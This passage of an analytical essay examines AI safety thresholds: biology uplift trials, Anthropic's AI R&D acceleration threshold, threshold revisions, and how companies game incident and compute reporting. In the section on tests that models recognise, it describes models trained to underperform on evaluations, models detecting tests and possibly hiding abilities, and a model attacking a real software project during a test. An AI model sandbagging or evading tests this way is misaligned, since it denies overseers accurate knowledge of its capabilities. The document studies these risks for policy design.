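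### How much AI helps novices with biology

Anthropic based its decision about Opus 4 partly on a controlled trial in which participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group could use only the internet, while others could also use a Claude model without its safeguards. The internet-only group scored 25% on average, the group with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42%, and the group with Opus 4 scored 63%, about 2.5 times the internet-only score. The margins of error were 11 to 13 percentage points. Anthropic considered the Opus 4 result close enough to its level of concern that it could not rule out the danger. The 1.82-fold increase in scores with Opus 4 came from a different task.

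Building a weapon takes practical laboratory skill as well as a good plan, however. In a randomised trial from June to August 2025, the research organisation Active Site gave 153 novices a series of laboratory tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic code. Four of the 77 who could use AI models completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet.

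The people with AI did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. For example, 69% of them succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55% of the others, though this difference could be due to chance. Pooling the results, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models may therefore have reduced novices' chances of success or more than doubled them.

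Only nine people completed the sequence, so the trial could easily have missed a real effect. For an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%, researchers would need roughly 320 people in each group, about four times as many as this trial had. Such a trial would be expensive, and developers would probably have released better models before it finished.

Anthropic has also tested whether its newest models can help experts with work closer to designing something new. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results for Claude Mythos 5.2. Participants had 16 hours to work on one of two problems. Of the 16 people who worked on the problem involving viruses that infect bacteria, 13 said they could not have finished in time without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. But no report scored above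 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how new its ideas were.

These figures depend on what graders and participants imagine would have happened without the model, so they are weaker evidence than a comparison with people who did not have it. Mowshowitz agrees that the model does not meet the threshold for new weapons, but argues that Anthropic should make clear what result would have met it.

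### What the safeguards cost legitimate users

Anthropic relies mainly on classifiers to prevent biological misuse, but they also block some harmless requests. Early in 2025 the company's researchers reported that an improved version refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary requests and increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. The refusals are spread unevenly, because a filter for dangerous biology is much more likely to block a virologist than someone who wants a recipe.

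The burden also depends on how cautious the company chooses to be. Because Fable 5.1 is better at hacking than earlier models, Anthropic gave its classifiers a wider safety margin and acknowledged that they would keep blocking some harmless requests. The classifiers block fewer harmless requests than Fable 5's did at launch, but they are still more likely to block a request than Claude Opus 5's.

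Researchers who need fewer restrictions can apply for vetted access to the Mythos version. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes separate verification programmes for the life sciences and for cybersecurity. Vetting reduces the harm of a false alarm for those who qualify, though applying may be harder for a small laboratory than for a large company.

Meeting a threshold does not guarantee that the safeguards work, either. A blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the company disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its chemical and biological classifiers. Anthropic therefore raised its estimate of the past risk, though only to "low". During the gap, users faced the drawbacks of the safeguards while part of the protection was missing.

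### Whether the early alarms were false

Google's alerts are the easiest to defend because they are meant to warn that a model is approaching the critical level, so an alert can be correct even if the model has not reached that level.

OpenAI's alarm about GPT-5.3 Codex was probably early. The model never completed the British institute's simulated network attack, but GPT-5.5, released about two months later, did. The simulation was not OpenAI's test for the High rating, so a model could qualify without completing it. Even if the alarm was false for GPT-5.3 Codex, OpenAI gained some practice with safeguards that it soon needed.

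The biological alarm of May 2025 is harder to judge. Opus 4 clearly helped people write plans, but AI models made no clear difference to who completed the work in Active Site's laboratory. The threshold concerned the ability to make and use a weapon, so the laboratory trial is more relevant, but it was too small to rule out the danger. By September 2026 a later Claude model had the ability that Anthropic had suspected in Opus 4, so the alarm was at most about 16 months early. Having the safeguards in place before they were clearly necessary seems reasonable, even though Anthropic blocked some users' harmless requests in the meantime.

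### A threshold for the pace of progress

Anthropic's threshold for AI research does not fit this pattern, because the company could suspect it for months without a single test that would settle the matter. The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives two ways to meet the threshold. One is for its models to become able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other is cumulative and has three conditions:

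- Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at double the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and at double the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three model generations.
- Automation of research or engineering could plausibly account for a substantial part of the increase, as opposed to more staff or more computing power.
- If the trend continues, progress seems likely to accelerate further.

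In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, which multiplies "effective compute" by 9. Two such years multiply it by 81 (9 × 9), so doubling the rate of progress means an 81-fold increase in one year.

This is a much higher bar than doubling how much researchers get done. If computing power still grows by a factor of 3 in a year, better algorithms must supply the remaining factor of 27 (81 ÷ 3). That equals three normal years of algorithmic progress, since 27 is 3 × 3 × 3.

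Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, extends the calculation to researchers' work. Cotra works at METR but took no part in its assessment of Anthropic. The calculation assumes that labour and computing power for experiments matter equally in finding better algorithms. If AI speeds up only the labour, tripling the rate of discovery requires about nine times as much labour (3²). To allow for uncertainty, Cotra gives a range of four to nine times at first, and perhaps ten after several months, because researchers use up the easier ideas faster.

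Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, close to Cotra's figure. Such reports are often unreliable, but if these are even roughly right, the threshold is a late signal. AI may already have changed how the company does almost all its research by the time overall progress has doubled.

The choice of baseline can delay the alarm further. In August, Anthropic was fairly confident that progress had sped up in 2025 for reasons other than AI. If a speedup with non-AI causes lasts for three model generations, the company could treat the faster pace as the new baseline, and the pace would have to double again from there. But Anthropic also believed its models had become a key factor in sustaining the faster pace, which would weaken the case for including all of it in the baseline.

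### How the estimates approached two

In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.6 could not replace an entry-level researcher. It relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, because the model had done too well on most of the company's tests for them to be informative. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* criticises the survey in detail. The most reassuring option was that the model was "unlikely", meaning a chance below 50%, to reach the threshold within three months. Employees who put the chance at 1% and at 49% would have had to give the same answer.

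Five of the 16 initially chose a less reassuring answer. Anthropic contacted them and concluded that they had misunderstood the question or had become more sceptical on reflection. One never directly answered the question about the threshold. METR found no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed them hard, but following up only with people who gave worrying answers can still bias the result.

METR agreed that the risk was very low, mainly because of its own tests and because the public had used the model for months without automating an important field of research. It also warned that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. A company that looked only for full automation could therefore miss the danger.

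In June, METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests, so the tasks could not establish the limit of its abilities. METR still thought it unlikely that the model could reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, and considered the model's progress roughly in line with the trend.

The estimates became much closer in the summer. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covered its models as of 15 July. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares the public version with the one METR could read. The public version put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was also just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do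 exceed this factor of 2 overall".

METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. Normal progress was about 16 points a year on the capabilities index that Anterola and colleagues used, so the difference between 1.97 and 2 is half a point a year. No one can measure AI progress that precisely. As METR suggested, "about two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

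METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic may plausibly have crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the models involved was low. If the threshold was met in July, Anthropic declared it almost four months late, but METR's view of the risk suggests that the delay did little damage.

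The next estimate, in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), was higher and drew on unusually deep access to the company's data. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR concluded capabilities were advancing at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025 (range roughly 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI was probably responsible for most of the increase. Cotra read the assessment as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

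Outsiders could not fully check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That is a legitimate concern, especially if the danger is that AI progress will become too fast. It also means that better evidence about such a threshold may be harder to publish.

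### One model below the threshold, one company above it

Anthropic announced the decision in a document for investors, which had to describe the risks to its business because it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Zinner traces how the wording changed over 15 days. On 26 October the company warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had occurred. On 2 November it added that this had already happened, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 10 November, said that the company had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

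The day before, Anthropic had released Mythos 5.2. In the system card, Anthropic judged that the model had not met the threshold, but called this assessment uncertain. METR (2026) had tested an early version and thought it was a substantial step above Fable 5.1 but unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research. METR made these observations in September, before completing its broader assessment.

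Mowshowitz strongly objected to the decision about Mythos 5.2 because METR had estimated a few days earlier that progress had roughly doubled. Zinner points out that both of Anthropic's statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research. Zinner's reading is more convincing, because the threshold allows Anthropic to rely on what it expects as well as what it has observed.

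Counting expectations makes sense because models take months to build, so by the time their scores show an acceleration, the research that caused it is over. But a forecast is hard to challenge. Anthropic did not say which future models it meant, how much it expected progress to speed up, or when, and its redactions prevented METR from sharing the company's forecasts.

It is also unclear what the decision requires. Anthropic's policy requires external review of a heavily redacted report on a model that crosses the threshold, and its conditional promises to delay also concern such models. But a rate of progress describes a company's whole research effort, and Anthropic has not named an existing model that crosses the threshold. It could therefore declare the threshold met even if some of the resulting duties do not apply until a later decision about a particular model. Two days after the filing,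 Zinner had found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. The company told investors that it was still evaluating the implications and would publish more.

### The training delay of November 2026

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported the news the same day, and *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the relevant passage. The delay was to last at least six weeks, from November to January. Its main purpose was to improve the security of the model's weights and the quality of its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. The company had decided that the next generation of models required a higher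 standard than it could then meet, and was not responding to an incident.

The passage does not mention the threshold, but the delay may be related to it. The delay began in the same month as the filing, and Anthropic's plans for when it meets the threshold include improving security and alignment. Amodei also announced that, as an experiment, the company would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, which directly addresses the danger that AI will speed up its own development.

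However, the policy probably did not require the delay. Its strongest promise to delay applies when Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, and Amodei wrote that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Concern about the pace of research most likely contributed to both the filing and the delay. This is an inference from the timing and the stated reasons, and Anthropic may have had other reasons.

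The six-week delay may also have little effect on the overall danger. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, calls the essay a step in the right direction but says it does not go far enough. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland argues for pausing AI research as soon as possible and then trying to negotiate an international slowdown. Anthropic could answer that the delay was meant to make one model safer, which it might do even if it barely changed when dangerous AI arrives.

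### Thresholds that changed near the point of crossing

Anthropic has revised its thresholds and the safeguards attached to them many times. Several changes came shortly before an important decision.

| Date | Change | Anthropic's reason | What was happening |
|---|---|---|---|
| **October 2024** | A model's ability to copy itself and survive leads to more tests, not automatic safeguards | At the level first chosen, this ability would not need ASL-3 | The first major revision of the policy |
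| **March 2025** | No promise to define the next level's tests before building models at the current level | Dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat groups | Two months before Opus 4 |
| **May 2025** | ASL-3 security need not stop sophisticated insiders | Theft by insiders adds little to the relevant risks | Eight days before Opus 4 |
| **February 2026** | The entry-level researcher threshold disappears | Part of a complete rewrite | The month Anthropic said it was becoming hard to rule out |
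| **May 2026** | The threshold for new weapons covers only models that replace scarce experts | This matches the threat better | Two weeks before Mythos 5 |
| **July 2026** | AI progress must actually double, not just be twice as fast as it would be without AI | The aim is to detect runaway self-improvement | A week before the date that METR reviewed |

The July change has the clearest effect on a close decision. Suppose AI progress would have slowed to half its normal rate, perhaps because new ideas had become harder to find, but help from AI kept it at the normal rate. AI would have doubled the pace of progress, but the threshold would not be met under the new wording. Anthropic argues that the trend in such a case might continue instead of accelerating. That fairly describes what Anthropic wants to detect, but AI that can double the pace of research is dangerous for other reasons too,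 and the slowdown that hides its effect might not last.

The timing of these changes does not prove that Anthropic made them to avoid crossing a threshold, because flaws in a threshold's wording are easiest to see when a model comes close to it. Anthropic also still applied the ASL-3 safeguards to Opus 4, and it declared the research threshold met four months after revising it, so not every change avoided action.

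Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, finds the new research threshold harder to understand but acceptable. The narrower threshold for new weapons worries Mowshowitz more, because a model might help in some way other than replacing a scarce expert. Mowshowitz no longer takes such thresholds literally. If a model crosses one harmlessly, Mowshowitz expects the company to change the threshold or find a way to ignore it. If a model is obviously dangerous but technically falls short, Mowshowitz expects the company to act anyway. On this view, the thresholds still show what a company cares about but no longer commit it to anything in advance.

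Other companies have also revised their lists. In April 2025 OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion, the ability to change people's beliefs, as a category in its Preparedness Framework, saying it would handle the risk through its other policies. It had rated several models Medium for persuasion, one level below High. But that September, Google DeepMind added a critical capability level for harmful manipulation. The two companies had similar technology in the same year, so the difference probably reflects disagreement about which risks belong in a safety framework more than new evidence about the models.

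A company needs to be able to correct a bad threshold, but it could do so without changing the rules for a model it is already assessing. It could apply the new wording only to models whose training starts after the change. For models already in training or in use, it could publish its decision under both the old and the new wording. If Anthropic had published both decisions in August, readers would have known whether the July revision affected the result.

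## How thresholds are gamed and incidents go unreported

A company can keep a threshold's wording but change what it counts, how hard it looks for incidents or what it reports. These changes are harder to notice than a change in wording. When Anthropic rewords a threshold, for example, anyone can compare the old text with the new one.

### Avoiding a single-event threshold

A company can stay below a single-event threshold by reading the definition narrowly. Some US states, for example, exempted breaches of encrypted data from their reporting rules, and companies then failed to report breaches in which the thieves had also taken the encryption key, according to research that Wei and Heim cite. In states that closed the loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%.

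Vague definitions cause similar trouble. When the US road safety regulator asked carmakers for documents about safety defects without specifying which ones it meant, some carmakers denied that the defects existed or had anything to do with safety. One later recalled its vehicles for the problem the regulator had identified.

A developer can also avoid discovering incidents. The 15-day deadline in California's SB 53 starts when the developer discovers an incident, so a developer that never searches its records may have nothing to report. Wei and Heim note that firms worried about lawsuits may deliberately keep fewer records. Lawmakers could start the deadline when a competent developer would have discovered the incident, but a regulator would then have to prove what a competent search would have found.

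A company could also call the event a test. SB 53 does not count deception in an evaluation designed to elicit it, and the EU's AI Act exempts systems and models built and used solely for scientific research and development. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) warns that companies could present commercial work as research. It compares this to Japan's use of a research exemption in international whaling rules, under which Japan killed about 330 whales a year.

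Tests need some exemption, because they are often meant to provoke bad behaviour safely. But Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during a test in July 2026. The exemption could end as soon as a model affects people or systems outside the test.

### Avoiding a cumulative threshold

A cumulative threshold gives a company a reason to split incidents into smaller groups. Suppose a company must redesign a chatbot feature after ten harmful incidents with the same cause in 30 days, and one fault causes 24 in that period. If the company counts them separately for three versions of the model, with eight incidents each, no count reaches ten and it doesn't have to redesign the feature.

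An aggregation rule like the one in European finance limits this, provided the company does not decide alone which incidents share a cause. But grouping can also hide incidents. If the duty applied only after three separate incidents, the company would prefer to treat all 24 as one. A regulator can guard against both problems by requiring companies to report the number of events and the total harm for each group.

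The company may also influence which period an incident falls in. Two incidents 25 days apart belong in the same 30-day window, but if the company dates each one from the end of its own investigation, and the second investigation takes ten days longer, they are recorded as 35 days apart. Using the date of the event prevents this, although an ongoing harm may not have a single date.

When a threshold depends on a baseline, a company benefits from using a broad definition of harm to measure the baseline and a narrower one afterward. Suppose it starts with 50 harmful conversations in each sample and must act if the count exceeds 60. The true number rises to 80, but the narrower definition picks up only 70% of them, so the company reports 56. To catch this, a regulator could require the company to keep its old samples and recount them whenever the definition changes.

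### French firms with 49 employees

Some of the best evidence on how companies respond to thresholds comes from France, where many duties have long begun at 50 employees. A firm of that size had to set up a health and safety committee, a profit-sharing scheme and a works council to represent its staff.

*Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) examined tax data from 1995 to 2007 and found a cluster of firms just below the 50-employee threshold and a sharp drop at 50. About 12% of firms had exactly 49 employees for two years running, compared with 4% that stayed at 47 and 2% that stayed at 52. The paper concluded that some productive firms chose not to grow. It estimated that the rules were equivalent in cost to a 2.3% tax on labour and reduced welfare by the equivalent of 3.4% of GDP, or 1.3% if wages could fall freely.

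But employers had declared those numbers themselves. *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds* (Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu, 2022) calculated firm sizes from social security records, which list every employee and are much harder to manipulate. The spike at 49 disappeared in these records. Many firms had apparently passed 50 employees and kept declaring 49 or fewer, some while more than 20 employees over the limit.

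Some of the errors were innocent, since about half of firms declared too few employees even when they were well below 50 and had nothing to gain. But the share rose to about 70% near the threshold. The tax authorities generally did not check the number, and a false one rarely led to a penalty.

Under-reporting also seems to have helped firms avoid their duties. Among firms with a single site, the share with a works council jumped from about 25% to 60% at a declared size of 50. The share did not jump at an actual size of 50, although the law based the duty on a measure of actual size.

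The two studies disagree about how much the threshold held back growth. Garicano and colleagues also found a weaker break in the social security data, but argued that their cost estimate held up because it rested mainly on the lower number of firms above 50 employees. Askenazy and colleagues found signs that the effect on growth was limited. Their study is more convincing about the spike itself, because it compares what firms declared with an independent record.

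The works council rule was also cumulative, since it applied once a firm had reached 50 employees in 12 months out of the past three years. A firm could have avoided it by reaching 50 in only 11 months, but Askenazy and colleagues found no cluster of firms at 11 months. This is only weak evidence that time windows are hard to game, because firms could more easily declare fewer employees.

### Whether AI developers stay below compute thresholds

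Nobody appears to have found a similar cluster of AI models just below a compute threshold. Yew and colleagues wrote in 2025 that there was little documentation of companies avoiding the AI Act by any route, partly because the law was new. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) raises the possibility that compute rules make companies less keen to release models above the threshold.

A cluster of models just below the threshold would be hard to detect even if it existed. Garicano and colleagues studied about 200,000 manufacturing firms. By contrast, the research group Epoch AI's count, which runs to about mid-2025, includes only 33 models that probably used at least 10^25 operations in training, the EU's threshold, and another 22 that it could not confidently place below it. Many developers do not publish the figure, so Epoch AI sometimes estimates it from test scores, with an average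 error of a factor of 2.2. An error of that size could make a model that used 8 × 10^24 operations appear to have used as few as 3.6 × 10^24 or as many as 1.8 × 10^25.

Three models on the list are just above the threshold, at about 1.1 × 10^25, so their developers do not seem to have tried hard to avoid it. But all three predate August 2025, when the EU's duties for such models began.

Companies may also have had little incentive to stay below the threshold. Yew and colleagues cite estimates that complying with the AI Act could cost up to €400,000 for some systems. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Epoch AI places above the threshold, cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, according to Amodei. A company would be unlikely to build a worse model to save around 1% of its training budget. Stricter duties, such as a long delay before release, would give it a much stronger reason to do so.

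A company may not need to build a worse model to stay below a threshold, however. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that existing compute thresholds count only training and attach no duties to inference, the computation a model uses when it answers. A developer can improve a model's answers by using more computation at inference, or use a large model to train a smaller one that performs nearly as well. Companies do both for ordinary commercial reasons, so even a cluster of models below the threshold would not prove that they were avoiding the law.

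*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes a useful threshold as a compromise between what regulators care about and what they can measure. Better accounting can make thresholds harder to game, though not impossible. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes seven principles for counting cost and computation consistently. One aim is to avoid discouraging safety work, which could happen if computation used to make a model safer pushed it over the threshold.

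### Tests that models recognise

A capability trigger can fail if the developer chooses easy tests or the model performs below its ability. Yew and colleagues point out that the AI Act gives companies a reason to choose benchmarks that make a model look less capable. They also cite experiments in which researchers trained versions of GPT-4 and Claude to underperform on chosen tests while keeping their abilities. Volkswagen did something similar with cars whose software reduced emissions during official tests. Yew and colleagues present such gaming as a risk and do not accuse any AI developer of it.

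A model might also recognise a test without being trained to, as GPT-6 Astra often did when researchers replayed the July attack. A model that recognises a test may still try to pass it, and Astra solved the British institute's hardest hacking range. The replays therefore cast more doubt on tests of how a model tends to behave than on tests of what it can do. But if a model ever had a reason to hide an ability, it could do so when it recognised a test.

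If a model may deliberately fail tests for a capability trigger, a success still proves that it has the capability, but a failure is much weaker evidence that it doesn't. A model that completes a simulated attack 5% of the time when it tries would have about a 5% chance of failing all of 59 attempts, in which case the tester would miss the capability. If the model recognised four out of five attempts as tests and deliberately failed those, its success rate would fall to 1%, and the tester would miss the capability about 55% of the time. The tester would need about 300 attempts to bring that risk back down to 5%. If the model recognised every attempt as a test and deliberately failed it, more testing would not help.

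A company that must add safeguards unless it can rule out a danger is therefore better protected than one that waits for tests to demonstrate the danger, but only if it doesn't treat poor scores as enough to rule the danger out. Incident triggers offer a partial check because they depend on what a model does in real use. They are not fully reliable either, since Mythos 5 sometimes generated arguments that its real targets were simulated.

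### Who sees the event and who sees the harm

Even an honest developer may not know that an incident has become serious. Gomez and colleagues call this "detection asymmetry". Developers can usually see the dangerous event but not its consequences, and the people who see the consequences often cannot connect them to the event.

| Incident | Who is likely to see the event | Who is likely to see the harm |
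|---|---|---|
| **Theft of model weights** | The developer's security staff | Victims of a later attack, and the police |
| **A chatbot encourages a delusion** | The user, and the developer if it checks the conversation | Family and doctors |
| **An AI agent attacks outside software** | Whoever runs the agent, if they read the logs | The software's maintainers and users |

The developer also has the least reason to report, because reports may lead to bad publicity, lawsuits or stricter duties. Gomez and colleagues see this as an argument for mandatory reporting. In November 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, found no public information about a framework for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. The companies may still have had internal procedures. OpenAI told the group that it had plans for responding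 to incidents, including thresholds for escalating them.

Requiring developers to report incidents still leaves out people who see only the harm. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page describes a state portal where developers and the public can report incidents confidentially. But under the text of SB 53 published by Counsel Stack, officials must review developers' reports and only "may" review the public's. Officials would therefore not have to read a report from a doctor who notices that several patients have had similar delusions after using the same chatbot.

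Aviation shows the value of collecting reports from several groups. One study estimated that the US authorities received reports of 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife. Wei and Heim note that most came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of all reports and added information to another 7%.

### Confidential reports in aviation

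American aviation also has a confidential system, the Aviation Safety Reporting System, to which pilots and other staff have sent more than two million reports since 1975. The FAA, the industry's regulator, has NASA run the system because NASA has no power to punish airlines. NASA removes details that identify the person reporting, and with some exceptions the FAA cannot use the reports to take action against anyone.

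The main benefit is information about near misses. Most safety incidents cause no harm, so a reporting system that covers only accidents misses most of the warnings. In one hospital study, 82% of reported incidents had caused no harm and less than 1% had caused major harm.

Copying the system has proved difficult. NASA also runs a version for American railways, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined, and some later left because they thought it was ineffective. Wei and Heim doubt that AI would be much easier. AI companies compete fiercely and are reluctant to share technical details. They have almost no labour unions, which help to run some of aviation's other reporting programmes. Close cooperation with the industry could also make a regulator too sympathetic to the companies it oversees.

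Even with confidential reporting in aviation, airlines must still report certain accidents to the regulator. Wei and Heim find that a single system rarely works well for both learning from mistakes and holding companies responsible. AI could also have two channels, with serious incidents going to a regulator and near misses to a separate body that cannot impose penalties. But a near miss as grave as the July attack should go to the regulator, because someone may need to stop the model.

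### When reporting costs more than silence

The strongest objection to heavy duties after a single report is that companies will stop reporting. Companies and individuals often give fear of liability as a reason for not reporting. In one survey, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not obtain the reports.

Suppose reporting an incident leads to a pause that costs the company $100 million. If the company stays silent, there is a 10% chance that the regulator finds out, orders the same pause and adds a fine of $1 million, New York's maximum for a first failure to report. Silence then costs about $10 million on average, a tenth of the cost of reporting. The fine would have to be $900 million for silence to cost as much as reporting.

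If a report instead led only to an investigation costing $1 million, a fine of $9 million would be enough. Raising the chance of discovery to 20% would reduce the necessary fine to $400 million in the first case and $4 million in this one. Making reports less costly and hidden incidents easier to find can therefore do more to encourage reporting than a modest increase in fines. The calculation leaves out reputation and conscience, which may also encourage honesty.

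Regulators can only lighten the consequences of reporting so far, because a dangerous model may need to be paused. A company that expects an investigation to lead to a pause will still be tempted to stay silent. Regulators could reduce or waive fines for companies that report promptly, while requiring the same safety measures however the incident came to light.

Mandatory reporting can also improve behaviour. Wei and Heim cite a study in which requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced complaints of identity theft by an average of 10.1%, possibly because the companies became more careful.

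Penalties for late reports work best when the first report can be short. A company that must explain an incident's cause within 72 hours may delay or guess. SB 53 allows developers to amend a report when they learn more, so a regulator can penalize late reports without demanding a finished investigation.

### Checks by outsiders and employees

Outside evaluators with access similar to that of staff could find hidden incidents more easily, because they could read incident logs, question engineers and check whether the company had split related events. With such access at Anthropic, METR could see how close the company's private estimate of AI progress was to the threshold.

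However, Anthropic chose to give METR this access and redacted much of the evidence before publication. An evaluator that depends on a company for access may hesitate to criticise it. A law could guarantee access and let the evaluator report directly to a regulator. Even then, evaluators could not read everything, and automated searches can miss incidents, as one of Anthropic's did.

Auditors can compare a company's declarations with records kept for another purpose, as Askenazy and colleagues did in France. They could check reported training compute against data centre bills, or the incident log against customer complaints. This method suits cumulative thresholds, where the danger often lies in many small omissions. An annual audit is much less useful for stolen weights, because it may uncover the theft months too late.

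Employees may know about incidents that were never logged. SB 53 protects employees who raise serious concerns if their job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A customer support worker who noticed a run of similar complaints might have to rely on California's more general whistleblower law. That worker might also see only a few of the complaints, especially if the company had divided them among several teams.
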